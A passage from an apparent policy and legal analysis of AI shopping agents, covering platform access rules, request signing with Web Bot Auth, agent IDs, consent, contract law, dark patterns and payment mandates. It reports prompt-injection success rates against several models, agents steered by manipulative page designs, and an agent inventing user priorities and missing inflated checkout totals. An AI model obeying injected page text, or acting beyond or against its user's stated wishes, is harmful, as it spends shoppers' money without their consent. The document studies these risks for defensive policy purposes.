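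US antitrust law helps developers less. The Supreme Court held in *Trinko*, a 2004 telephone case, that even a monopolist can usually choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which an Aspen ski resort ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller competitor. Amazon never had such an arrangement with Perplexity. A joint boycott would be easier to challenge, as the German banks discovered, but each of the US banks that restricted agents in October could say it had decided alone.

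### What a mandate would cost

Building and running an interface costs money, and customers may not use it. A review that Australia's banking association commissioned in 2024 estimated that banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the country's data-sharing scheme, while only 0.31 per cent of their customers were using it at the end of 2023. The banks had an interest in making the scheme look wasteful, but the contrast with Britain is large enough to show that a mandate doesn't guarantee users. The expense would burden small shops most. Requiring shops only to stop blocking identified agents would be much cheaper, although they would still have to pay for extra traffic and mistaken orders.

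Security is a better reason for caution with agents than it was with aggregators. The libertarian Cato Institute's *GUARD Financial Data Act Reflects Misguided Pro-Regulatory Consensus* warns that screen-scraping could remain a security risk even after customers have read a disclosure. An AI agent adds the risk of prompt injection, which a disclosure doesn't remove. A shop that had to admit every agent would need the power to cut one off quickly after an attack. PSD2 lets a bank refuse access if it has evidence to justify the refusal, but requires the bank to report it. That seems a reasonable model here, provided someone reviews the reports.

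Platforms also object to free-riding. A shop pays for product photographs, moderates reviews and answers questions, and an agent could read all of it and then buy the cartridge from a cheaper competitor. People have always done this, and shops have no right to stop them. But agents could do it on nearly every purchase, and a shop that rarely won the sale would have less reason to pay for good information. A small fee for each visit would compensate the shop, but a platform that wanted to keep agents out could set a fee that none of them could afford. JPMorgan's first prices worried Plaid for the same reason. Any right to charge would therefore need a limit.

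A mandate could leave users with less access than they have now. A platform that offers an official interface can more easily justify blocking other forms of access, and it may put only the legal minimum into that interface. A shop's API might allow orders but omit discounts or the reviews that would help an agent choose. US banks gained similar control when tokens replaced passwords. Europe's experience suggests that regulators can correct this, but slowly.

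The most workable rule would probably require only the largest platforms to admit agents. They would have to admit any agent that identified itself, acted at roughly the pace of a human customer and did only what the customer had asked, unless they could show a regulator evidence of harm. Legislators would still have to decide whether Amazon could charge for the advertising revenue it lost. PSD2 offers little guidance on that, because banks never depended on selling sponsored listings.

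## How can an agent identify itself to a website, and should it have to?

A rule that admits only agents that identify themselves will work only if shops can check the identification. Shops can't do this with the most common method, the user-agent string, because it is a line of text where a developer puts the agent's name, and anyone else can copy it. A scraper could use the name of a respected shopping agent, and the shop might respond by blocking the real one. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists this kind of mistake among the reasons operators of honest bots want a better way to identify them.

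An honest developer may also have a technical reason to leave the agent's name out. Websites sometimes adjust their pages to the browser named in the string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. A developer may therefore use a string like the one Amazon objected to in Comet without meaning to deceive, but the shop still can't tell from it whether the visitor is a person or an agent.

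Some developers also publish the internet addresses their agents use. These are harder to fake, because an impostor would have to send requests and receive replies at one of those addresses. But most developers rent their addresses from cloud companies. A rented address may have a bad reputation because of its previous user, and a developer that moves to another cloud company has to rebuild its reputation. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive.

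Address lists don't work at all for local agents, because their requests come from the shopper's home connection. The developer can't list that connection, and the shopper's family probably uses it too.

A developer could instead agree on a secret code with each shop. That suits a partnership like the one between OpenAI and Walmart, but not an agent that might visit any of 10,000 shops.

### Signing the toner order

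Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent sign its requests without any earlier arrangement with the website. It builds on RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. If a cloud agent were buying the toner, it would work like this:

1. The developer creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
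2. When the agent is ready to place the order, its software chooses which parts of the request to protect and uses the private key to compute a signature over them.
3. The shop reads the developer's domain from the request and fetches the public key from that domain. It can keep a copy for later requests.
4. The shop checks that the signature matches the request it received and has not expired. If anyone changed a signed part on the way, the check fails.
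5. The shop applies its own policy. It might accept the order, ask the shopper to confirm it or turn the agent away.

This is a simplified version of the request, with shortened values and made-up domains:

```
POST /checkout/place-order
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Chrome
Content-Digest: sha-256=:9fT2:
Signature-Agent: sig1="agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
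    created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
    nonce="k7Qz"; keyid="ba3e64"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB4x:
```

| Field | What it does in the toner order |
|---|---|
| POST and Host | Submit the order to the shop's checkout page, as any browser would |
| User-Agent | Names the browser, with no proof |
| Content-Digest | Gives a fingerprint of the order details, which changes if someone turns one cartridge into 40 |
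| Signature-Agent | Tells the shop which domain holds the developer's public key |
| Signature-Input, in parentheses | Lists what the signature covers: the type of request, the shop's domain, the page, the order details and the developer's domain |
| created, expires | Make the signature valid for 60 seconds, counted from the start of 1970 |
| nonce | Supplies a value for one use, so that the shop can reject a copied request |
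| keyid | Picks the right key if the developer has published several |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | Holds the result of the calculation with the private key |

The draft standard requires less protection than this. A signature may cover only the shop's domain and the developer's. It would then be valid for any page on the shop's site and any order details until it expired, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. Someone who obtained a copy could send a different request in the agent's name, although they would also need the shopper's session cookie to buy anything from the account. Meunier and Major left the fingerprint of the order details optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. That makes sense for crawlers, but a shop would be wise to require the fingerprint before it accepts an order. The draft lets a website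 refuse a request and ask for a new signature that covers more of it.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. The signature covered the website, the page and the type of request, and it expired after an hour. The user-agent string identified the agent as Chrome, so only the signature and its accompanying fields showed that the request came from the agent.

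### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at agent.example signed those parts of the request. It also lets the shop recognise the same party next month, even if the developer has replaced the key, because the domain stays the same.

The signature doesn't prove that the shopper wanted toner. If a malicious product description tricked the agent into ordering 40 cartridges, its signature on that order would be just as valid. The signature also doesn't show who runs agent.example, since anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. A developer whose agent gets a bad reputation can switch to a new domain. Web Bot Auth is therefore much better at stopping people from impersonating a developer the shop already trusts than at helping the shop decide whether to trust a new one.

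Stolen keys are another weakness, because the draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. The developer can remove a stolen key from the published file, but each shop will accept it until its copy of the file expires. The draft's sample file lets shops keep their copies for a day.

Shops also can't assume that an unsigned request comes from a person. Most web requests carry no signature, whether people or programs send them, and Meunier and Major warn websites not to conclude anything from a missing signature.

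Local agents are harder to fit into this system than cloud agents. A cloud agent's private key can stay on the developer's servers. If the developer put the same key into a browser that millions of people install, somebody would extract it and sign whatever they liked. The developer's server could sign each request instead, but that would slow the agent down and give the developer a record of every page the agent opened. A separate key for each device would avoid both problems, but shops could use it to track a person across the web. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals for this reason. The browser would also have to sign only the agent's clicks, not the shopper's.

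A developer that rents its remote browser from another company faces a simpler problem, because the draft allows two signatures on one request. The shop can then see that both companies handled the order, but it can't tell whether the developer authorized the browser company to act on the developer's behalf.

### A draft that companies already use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up the Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025. The group's charter, published on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers AI agents that act for users but excludes authenticating the users themselves and keeping reputation scores for bots.

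The group left its first meeting without a clear view of its scope, according to the slides in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*. The charter set April 2026 as the target for sending a finished specification to the IETF's leadership, but Meunier and Major's text became a working group draft only in September. It was not yet a standard then, and its format was still changing.

Companies have started using it anyway. OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, though its instructions for websites still show an older form of one field. The instructions list four companies that check the signatures automatically for their customers: Akamai and Cloudflare, which handle traffic for many websites; HUMAN, a bot-detection company; and Vercel, a web host whose customers don't have to set anything up. Amazon's shop turns agents away, but its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, added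 signature checks to its firewall in late 2025 and offers agent developers a hosted browser that can sign requests.

The verification companies add information of their own. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* labels access by OpenAI's agent "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. The label helps a shop that wants to treat a customer's agent differently from a crawler. However, it comes from Cloudflare's directory, and the signature alone doesn't prove it.

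### Which of a million agents?

A developer's domain is an imprecise identifier, because one developer may have agents working for a million people at once. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. If an agent tried to buy 40 cartridges, the shop could tell the developer which session had gone wrong. The developer could stop that session and look for the page that misled the agent, and the shop would have less reason to block everyone else's agents.

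Each ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, called attributes, which could include the developer's name, safety test results, earlier incidents and any other agents that the instance had created. Some attributes would be too sensitive to show every shop, such as an agent's instructions, which may contain private details about its user. The proposal therefore lets different parties see different attributes, so a regulator might learn the user's identity while the shop didn't.

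An ID also has to be hard to misuse. An attacker might alter it, forge a new one or attach a real ID to a different agent. Digital signatures would help with the first two, but preventing the third requires linking the ID to what that particular agent does. Web Bot Auth could provide part of that link, since an agent may sign extra fields, which could include a session number.

Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs. They thought IDs were most justified when an AI system makes payments or contacts people, and they wanted services to stay open to systems without IDs, perhaps with a lower limit on requests.

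*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later put these IDs into a larger system. "Identity binding" would link an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal case. "Certification" would let somebody vouch for an agent's properties, such as what data it collects or how much it may do without asking, and withdraw that assurance later. The agent ID would carry the certificates.

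Binding the toner agent to its user would add little, because the shop already has the shopper's account, address and card. It is more likely to lack the developer's name. Binding would help more on a discussion site, where an account may reveal nothing about the person behind it. Certification would help a shop deal with developers it had never heard of, but a certificate only describes how an agent behaved when tested. The 2025 paper acknowledges that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, and shops won't build support for IDs that few agents carry.

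A more modest proposal from engineers at the IETF, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which a developer would state its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The file would be easy to publish, but the information in it would be self-reported.

### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer, Kevin Feng and colleagues, has the most systematic evidence on whether agents identify themselves. It examined the public documentation of 30 prominent AI agents as of December 31, 2025. For 21, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI, to users or anyone else. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check, and only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

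The researchers took these figures from documents and didn't test what the agents sent to websites, so an agent with no stated policy may still identify itself. Thirteen of the 30 were business automation platforms, which may rarely visit online shops, and only five were browser agents. The six that resembled Chrome users may not all have been disguised deliberately, since a local agent that runs in Chrome on a home computer will look like a Chrome user unless its developer adds something to identify it. The index also found clearer cases, such as Browser Use's agent, which is marketed as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

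DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* states that 80 per cent of agents don't identify themselves properly and 80 per cent of websites don't check. DataDome sells bot detection, so it benefits from alarm about both. The figure for websites still matters, because a developer gains nothing from signing requests that nobody verifies.

### Do bot-disclosure laws cover shopping agents?

Most bot-disclosure laws are meant to protect people from being fooled by a machine, so they are hard to apply when a machine deals with another machine. The most prominent is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, its first paragraph has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

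An agent that fills in a checkout form is interacting with the shop's software, and the shopper who sent it already knows it is an AI system. The paragraph therefore doesn't appear to require any disclosure to the shop. It could apply later if the agent opens a chat with a human employee to return the purchase, but the employee would only have to be told that the agent is an AI system. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that people who know they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one, so they may have nobody to complain to.

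Other parts of Article 50 deal with content. Providers must make AI-generated text, images and sound detectable as such, with some exceptions, and certain deepfakes and published texts need a visible disclosure. These rules could affect an agent's product review, but they don't require a signature on the request that submits it.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an automated account whose posts or actions are almost all the work of software. That definition probably doesn't cover an ordinary account that a shopper sometimes lets an agent use. The agent also doesn't deceive the shop about the order, since the shopper wants one cartridge and will pay for it. Utah and Maine have laws about the reverse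 case, in which a business uses AI to talk to consumers.

None of these laws requires the toner agent to identify itself to the shop, so for now that duty comes mainly from contracts like Amazon's. Meunier and Major list regulatory compliance as the first reason for agents to identify themselves, but a signature in a request's hidden fields wouldn't satisfy a law that requires telling a person. A legislature that wanted agents to identify themselves to websites would have to require it separately.

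### Why require it?

A shop needs to know when an agent is present to make an informed choice about how to treat it. The shop may be happy to sell to agents, or it may want to ask the shopper to confirm large orders. Supporters of the platforms can fairly say that if a shop's refusal should count at all, a developer shouldn't be able to get around it by disguising the agent. TollBit (2025), which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, wants the law to require identification and argues that presenting a bot as a human "has no legitimate justification". TollBit has a commercial interest in this, because its customers can't charge a bot they mistake for a reader.

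Tracing incidents is a stronger reason, partly because it doesn't depend on whether shops should be free to refuse agents. Suppose 500 customers of the toner shop receive the wrong cartridge in one week. If the orders were signed, the shop could see that they all came from one developer's agent and warn the developer that afternoon. Without signatures, the mistakes would look unrelated. Signatures would also help the sister whose address is in the account, because somebody could at least establish which company's agent had read her address.

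Identification also lets websites set rules more precise than a ban. A shop could let agents search but require customers to confirm payment, or give a reliable agent a higher request limit than a new one. Blocking by internet address, the usual alternative, affects everyone who shares the address. Nottingham observes that people blocked by mistake often get no explanation and no way to appeal.

Identification would also help websites understand their own traffic. In *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases*, Needham and Craig (2025) estimated that bots made about 23 per cent of requests to the BBC's website, even though the BBC used robots.txt to turn many of them away. They said the scale was hard to assess because identification was so inaccurate. But a count of signed requests would miss every bot that didn't sign, including most of the ones the BBC is trying to keep out.

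A legal duty to identify agents has the same limitation, because fraudsters would ignore it and honest developers would bear the burden of complying. Number plates are worth having even though some criminals fake them, and this duty might be too, but only if regulators punished developers who broke it.

### Why not?

The main objection to identification is that it makes it easy for websites to refuse agents. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, warn that shops could single out price-comparison bots, while employers and landlords could block bots that look for discrimination. A researcher can hardly test whether a housing site shows different flats to different people after telling the site about the test. Amazon could also block Comet, which competes with Amazon's own shopping assistant.

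A shop could also let the agent in but show it different information than it shows people. Nottingham reports anecdotal evidence that websites already withhold commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from bots they don't trust. A toner shop could hide discounts from identified agents, or quote them $58 for a cartridge that costs a person $52. The shopper might never find out, because an agent that stayed within its $60 limit would report a successful purchase.

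Identifying an agent can also reveal private information about its user. If only one company makes shopping agents for blind people, any shop that sees its signature can infer that the customer is probably blind. A shop that logs signatures would hold that information about named customers, most of whom wouldn't know they had disclosed it.

The objection about gatekeepers is more complicated. In principle, anyone who can pay for a domain name can use Web Bot Auth, and it should help small developers because their reputation would no longer depend on rented IP addresses. But many shops will let Cloudflare, Akamai or another company that filters their traffic decide which agents to admit. A new developer could sign every request correctly and still be blocked across thousands of websites because one of those companies hadn't put it in a trusted category.

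Nottingham's paper records the concern that a standard could lead to every bot having to authenticate itself on the web, which would favour large companies. The working group is chartered to avoid architectural bottlenecks, but engineers can't stop a shop from buying a filter that accepts only bots from well-known companies. Nottingham also writes that some bots are powerful too. A shop dealing with an agent from Google or OpenAI may be the weaker party, and it will have more trouble negotiating if it can't identify the agent.

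### Narrower duties

Legislators could require agents to identify themselves and prohibit platforms from refusing an agent because of who built it. Platforms could still refuse an agent because of its behavior. Signatures would make the prohibition easier to enforce, since a regulator could check whether a platform treated two well-behaved agents differently.

But Amazon could comply with the rule by refusing all outside agents equally. To prevent that, the rule would have to compare an agent with a human customer doing the same thing, which would make it a right of access. European open banking law grants such a right. In return for identifying itself with a certificate, a company can insist that a bank let it in. Web Bot Auth offers developers no such benefit. Without one, a general duty to identify agents would mostly strengthen platforms that already refuse them.

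A second possibility is to require identification only when an agent buys something, posts something or changes an account. The toner agent could compare cartridges on 30 public pages without signing, then sign the order. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly recommends starting with payments and contact with people. Price comparison and most research would be unaffected because they depend on reading. Another reason to require identification for posts is that other customers may rely on a review because they think a person tried the product.

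Such a limit would do little for publishers, because heavy traffic and article-copying come from bots that read pages. A shop could also still turn an agent away at the checkout, after it had chosen what to buy. But mistakes at the checkout cost money and are hard to reverse, and the shop already knows who the customer is, so a signature there reveals less new information. This duty seems the easiest to justify for cloud agents. For local agents, legislators would do better to wait until developers have a safe way to sign from a user's own device.

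Agents could also identify themselves without giving a name. Web Bot Auth already allows something close to this, because a domain can serve as a pseudonym. A website's operator can recognize a returning party without necessarily knowing who it is, and can still block the pseudonym. A pseudonym protects the identity of a small research project better than that of a famous company.

Rescorla and Barnes go further and propose anonymous credentials. An organisation they call an anchor vets the developer, for example by checking that it is a registered company. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing anything else, to show the shop that some anchor has approved it. The shop issues a credential with a limit on requests. It can enforce the limit for each agent and exclude agents that no anchor has vetted, but it can't tell from the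 credential whether a visitor comes from Perplexity or from a university. It may still be able to guess from other clues, such as the agent's internet address.

This would address the worry about blocking competitors better than any other proposal here, but the shop couldn't ban one badly behaved developer or check how a particular agent had used the site. Two agents could pool their allowances by dividing up the websites they visit, and a developer might collect several credentials if vetting took little money or effort. Its designers describe the system as an early draft with little security analysis so far.

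Anonymity also removes the main benefit of identification, because the shop with 500 wrong cartridges wouldn't know whom to call. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, which could solve this problem. The agent would be anonymous to the shop, but the intermediary would keep a sealed record of the agent's developer and open it after a serious incident. Somebody would still have to decide which incidents were serious enough, and an intermediary that most shops relied on could become as powerful a gatekeeper as the verification companies.

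## What has the user consented to, and how can that be proved?

A shop can use a signature on a request to identify whose agent is ordering toner, but not to confirm that the shopper wanted that order. The shop would also need to know what the shopper agreed to, which the shopper often hasn't fully decided. For example, "Buy me some toner, up to $60" sets a price limit but doesn't specify a brand or seller.

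### What one sentence authorizes

With an instruction like this, the shopper has plainly given the agent permission to enter the account and, separately, to do a class of acts there, such as searching and buying. They can't have given a third permission, to buy this cartridge from this seller at $55, because no such order existed when they typed the sentence.

The agent decides whatever the shopper's instructions leave open. On a marketplace, a dozen sellers may offer the same cartridge with different return policies. The checkout page may offer a discount for subscribing to monthly deliveries. The shop may also have changed its terms of service since the last order, perhaps adding an arbitration clause, and ask the shopper to accept them. The shopper may not have known that any of these decisions would come up.

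People can consent to decisions by leaving them to someone else. Someone who tells a friend to buy whatever is cheapest can't complain about the brand. Consent is in doubt when an agent makes choices the user didn't know they were delegating, or invents preferences for them. In *CAVEAT*, a benchmark of simulated online shops, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for products with two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, and varied only which quality came first in the request. In 86 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the first quality. Its reasoning described that quality as the user's priority, although the user had stated none.

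A sensible default would let the agent choose among options of the kind the user asked for, but require it to check with the user before making any other kind of commitment, such as a recurring payment or new legal terms. Some agents already do this. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on mock websites, Anthropic's agent paused before accepting terms of service, and OpenAI's Operator also paused before creating an account or sharing a location. Agents that other developers had built on general chat models didn't pause.

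### Do the agent's clicks bind the shopper?

US law had rules for contracts made by software long before AI agents could shop. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, as an online shop and its customer normally have.

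UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing each step. The shop's checkout software fits that definition, and the shopper's AI agent probably does too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes. Section 14, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". So the shopper can't escape the toner order merely because they never saw the checkout page.

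Federal law is similar. Under the E-SIGN Act, in force since 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

Most of the difficulty is in that proviso, because these statutes remove one objection to contracts made by software but don't settle which of an agent's clicks count as its user's. Maine's version of section 14, in the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, leaves the terms of the contract to the ordinary law that applies to it, so a court could still refuse to enforce a term that the shop hid or that is grossly unfair.

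The shopper is probably bound by an ordinary purchase, because the agent bought the toner they asked for and buying anything involves accepting the shop's usual conditions of sale. The subscription is harder to judge. If courts borrow from the law on human representatives, an instruction to buy one cartridge wouldn't give the agent actual authority to sign up for monthly deliveries. But the shop could rely on apparent authority, under which people are responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think they had authorized. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider it uncertain how these doctrines will adapt to AI.

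The shop's argument is probably stronger if the agent doesn't identify itself, because the shop then sees only a click from its customer's own account. The argument would be weaker if the shop had designed the page so that people would miss the subscription.

Section 10 of UETA, its main protection against mistakes, lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with the other side's electronic agent if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly and not benefit from the goods. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the rule can cover purchases by AI agents. It advises developers to have users confirm purchases, partly because a contract can't take this protection away.

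The rule works well for a person who types 40 instead of 4 on a page that gives no chance to correct it. It works less well when an AI agent places the order, because the shopper's own software then makes the mistake. Most checkouts also show a summary before the final button, which probably counts as an opportunity to correct the order.

*The Load-Bearing Word*, a TinyFish newsletter, describes a 1999 memorandum that warned UETA's drafters about this. The memorandum proposed treating an agent's operations as its user's own acts, while keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". Those defences would suit AI agents well, but section 14 doesn't include them.

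Virginia comes closer in a separate statute, the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, under which a court may grant relief when an electronic agent accepted an offer because of fraud or electronic mistake. But that statute covers software and other digital information, so it wouldn't help with toner. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (ICT Policy Africa, 2011) is stricter on users. It generally binds people who use an electronic agent whether or not they reviewed the terms, while the other party is bound only by terms that a person could have reviewed.

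### Pages that steer an agent

Even if an agent's click legally binds the shopper, it may not reflect what they wanted. Many websites use dark patterns, which are designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, that push visitors into choices they didn't intend. Researchers have tested whether these designs also work on agents.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that dark patterns worked much more often on agents than on people. In 600 tasks on generated websites, they succeeded in 60 to 79 per cent of attempts against agents and 31 per cent against people. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites and found almost no difference between the two groups. The 29 human participants, who were mostly young and well educated, avoided 67.5 per cent of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent.

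The two studies' results differ most for false signs of popularity. These misled every agent at least 60 per cent of the time in tests by Cuvin and colleagues, but no agent more than 8 per cent of the time in tests by Guo and colleagues. The results evidently depend a lot on how researchers build the page, so neither study's overall rate is a good guide to how often agents go wrong on real sites.

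Preselected options are a more consistent problem. In Guo and colleagues' study, human participants avoided them 44 per cent of the time and the agents between 13 and 37 per cent. If the toner shop ticked the subscription box in advance, many customers would miss it, and the agents in that study would miss it more often.

Telling an agent to be careful doesn't reliably help. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) raised the checkout total by 20 per cent without explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 consistently failed to detect such changes, even when it was instructed to check the total and stop if it looked abnormal. The same increase would take a $55 cartridge to $66, over the shopper's limit.

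A shop can also steer an agent without making false statements. Li and colleagues gave their simulated shops sponsored listings, biased rankings, costs that appeared late and five other common sales techniques. Across five families of models, agents bought the product that best met the request in 78.6 per cent of runs without these techniques and 17.3 per cent with all eight. Real shops may be milder, but sponsored listings alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 100 to 63.3 per cent. The agents often bought something that met the user's firm requirements, so a shopper who received a compatible cartridge for under $60 might never learn that the agent had missed a better one.

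Cuvin and colleagues reported that larger models and longer reasoning tended to make agents easier to manipulate. Li and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. In their main simulated shop, with every technique switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 51.7 to 90 per cent when it reasoned for longer. Their finding is probably the better guide to agents in late 2026. However, in a shop with 2,112 products, the same model at the same high reasoning setting never found the best product in 50 runs, and every run stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

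The researchers raised that score to 80 per cent by having the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and giving it a tool to check its evidence before buying. The tool accounted for most of the gain. Asking for the same behaviour in the prompt raised the score to only 13.3 per cent.

### Pages that take an agent over

Prompt injection is a more serious failure of consent, because the agent acts on a stranger's instructions. Anthropic has warned that every webpage, advertisement and embedded document could carry such an attack.

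Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Citing the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that an attacker's first attempt to hijack the model through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later results from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to run 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model.

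| Agent | Success rate without added safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, per attempt | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Newer Claude models, per attempt | 0.09% | 0% |

The first row comes from a different test and counts repeated attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Trajectory Labs also left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Even so, the results improved greatly within a few months. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time.

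TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that later model as significantly more robust.

Even a very low attack success rate matters on the open web, because an attacker can put the same text in front of many agents. If an attack worked once in a thousand visits and 100,000 agents read the product page, it would hijack about 100 of them. No successes in 720 attempts is reassuring about those 72 scenarios, but attackers can keep inventing new ones. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

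### Do people read what they approve?

An agent can ask for the user's approval before doing anything important, but evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, suggests that people soon stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. Because most of the requests are probably harmless, Anthropic had a research company test 1,053 paid participants by replacing one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

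The participants weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shopper with a saved card. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic made the check the default for many Claude Code users in August, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. Willison agreed that the check was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

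An automated check may well be safer than asking a tired user for approval, but it only predicts what the user would allow. A developer that relies on that prediction hasn't shown, for example, that a shopper agreed to a subscription.

People seem to engage more when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans they were asked to approve, against 3 per cent of individual permission requests. For the toner order, one question before payment would probably work better than ten along the way. It could show the seller, the full price, any repeat charge and any new terms.

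Supervising an agent gives people mixed protection against manipulative design. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people did half of 16 tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator doing the rest. In 14 of the tasks, they avoided manipulation at least as often when supervising as when they worked alone, often by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. Their success rate against bad default settings rose from 33 to 80 per cent. Yet supervisors noticed fewer of the manipulative designs, because they followed the agent's path and paid little attention to the rest of the page. One participant never saw the products the agent had passed over. Similarly, a shopper who approves a summary screen may know exactly what they are buying but not what else was on offer.

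### Writing the permission down

Engineers have tried to give the agent less power in the first place, so that less depends on the user's attention. South and colleagues propose doing this by extending OAuth, the system of limited tokens that replaced shared bank passwords, together with OpenID Connect, a standard for proving who someone is through an account they already have. For the toner order, their scheme would use three linked records:

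1. The shopper logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token that identifies the shopper.
2. The shopper or the developer registers the agent there, and the agent gets a token describing what it is and who runs it.
3. The shopper signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends, and can give an address where the shop can check whether the shopper has cancelled it.
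4. The agent presents these records to the shop, which verifies them before granting access.

The shop could then see that this shopper had given this agent a limited permission, which neither a password nor a developer's signature shows. But the identity provider could track which services each person's agent visits. South and colleagues discuss other credentials that would reveal less, but these need more work before millions of people could use them.

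It's harder to specify exactly what the agent may do. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as which pages, files or accounts an agent may use, from limits on tasks, such as "buy suitable toner". Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly. Task limits usually have to be written in natural language, which a model may misread, and a malicious page may contain text that causes the model to ignore them. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the user's words into strict rules about resources, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces.

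This would stop a hijacked agent from opening the shopper's bank account, whatever instructions the toner page contained. But users may miss a mistake in the translated rules, especially if the rules are long.

### A mandate from instruction to payment

Payment companies have a narrower problem, because a purchase has a price, a seller and a list of goods. They have generally built their systems assuming that a person presses the buy button on a trusted website, as the designers of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) point out. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* says that Google announced this standard in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay.

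The first version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, as *Agents of Commerce* explains. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it covers one exact purchase. If the shopper wants the agent to buy the toner without asking again, the process works like this:

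1. The shopper asks for a black cartridge for a particular printer, at no more than $60 including delivery. The agent turns this into an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. A trusted screen shows the shopper these limits and obtains a signature. This screen has to run on ordinary code, because AP2 treats the AI agent itself as a possible attacker. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief can't use them with a different one, and should expire as soon as is practical.
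3. The agent finds a cartridge at $55. The shop sends back a signed description of the order, which serves as the signed cart.
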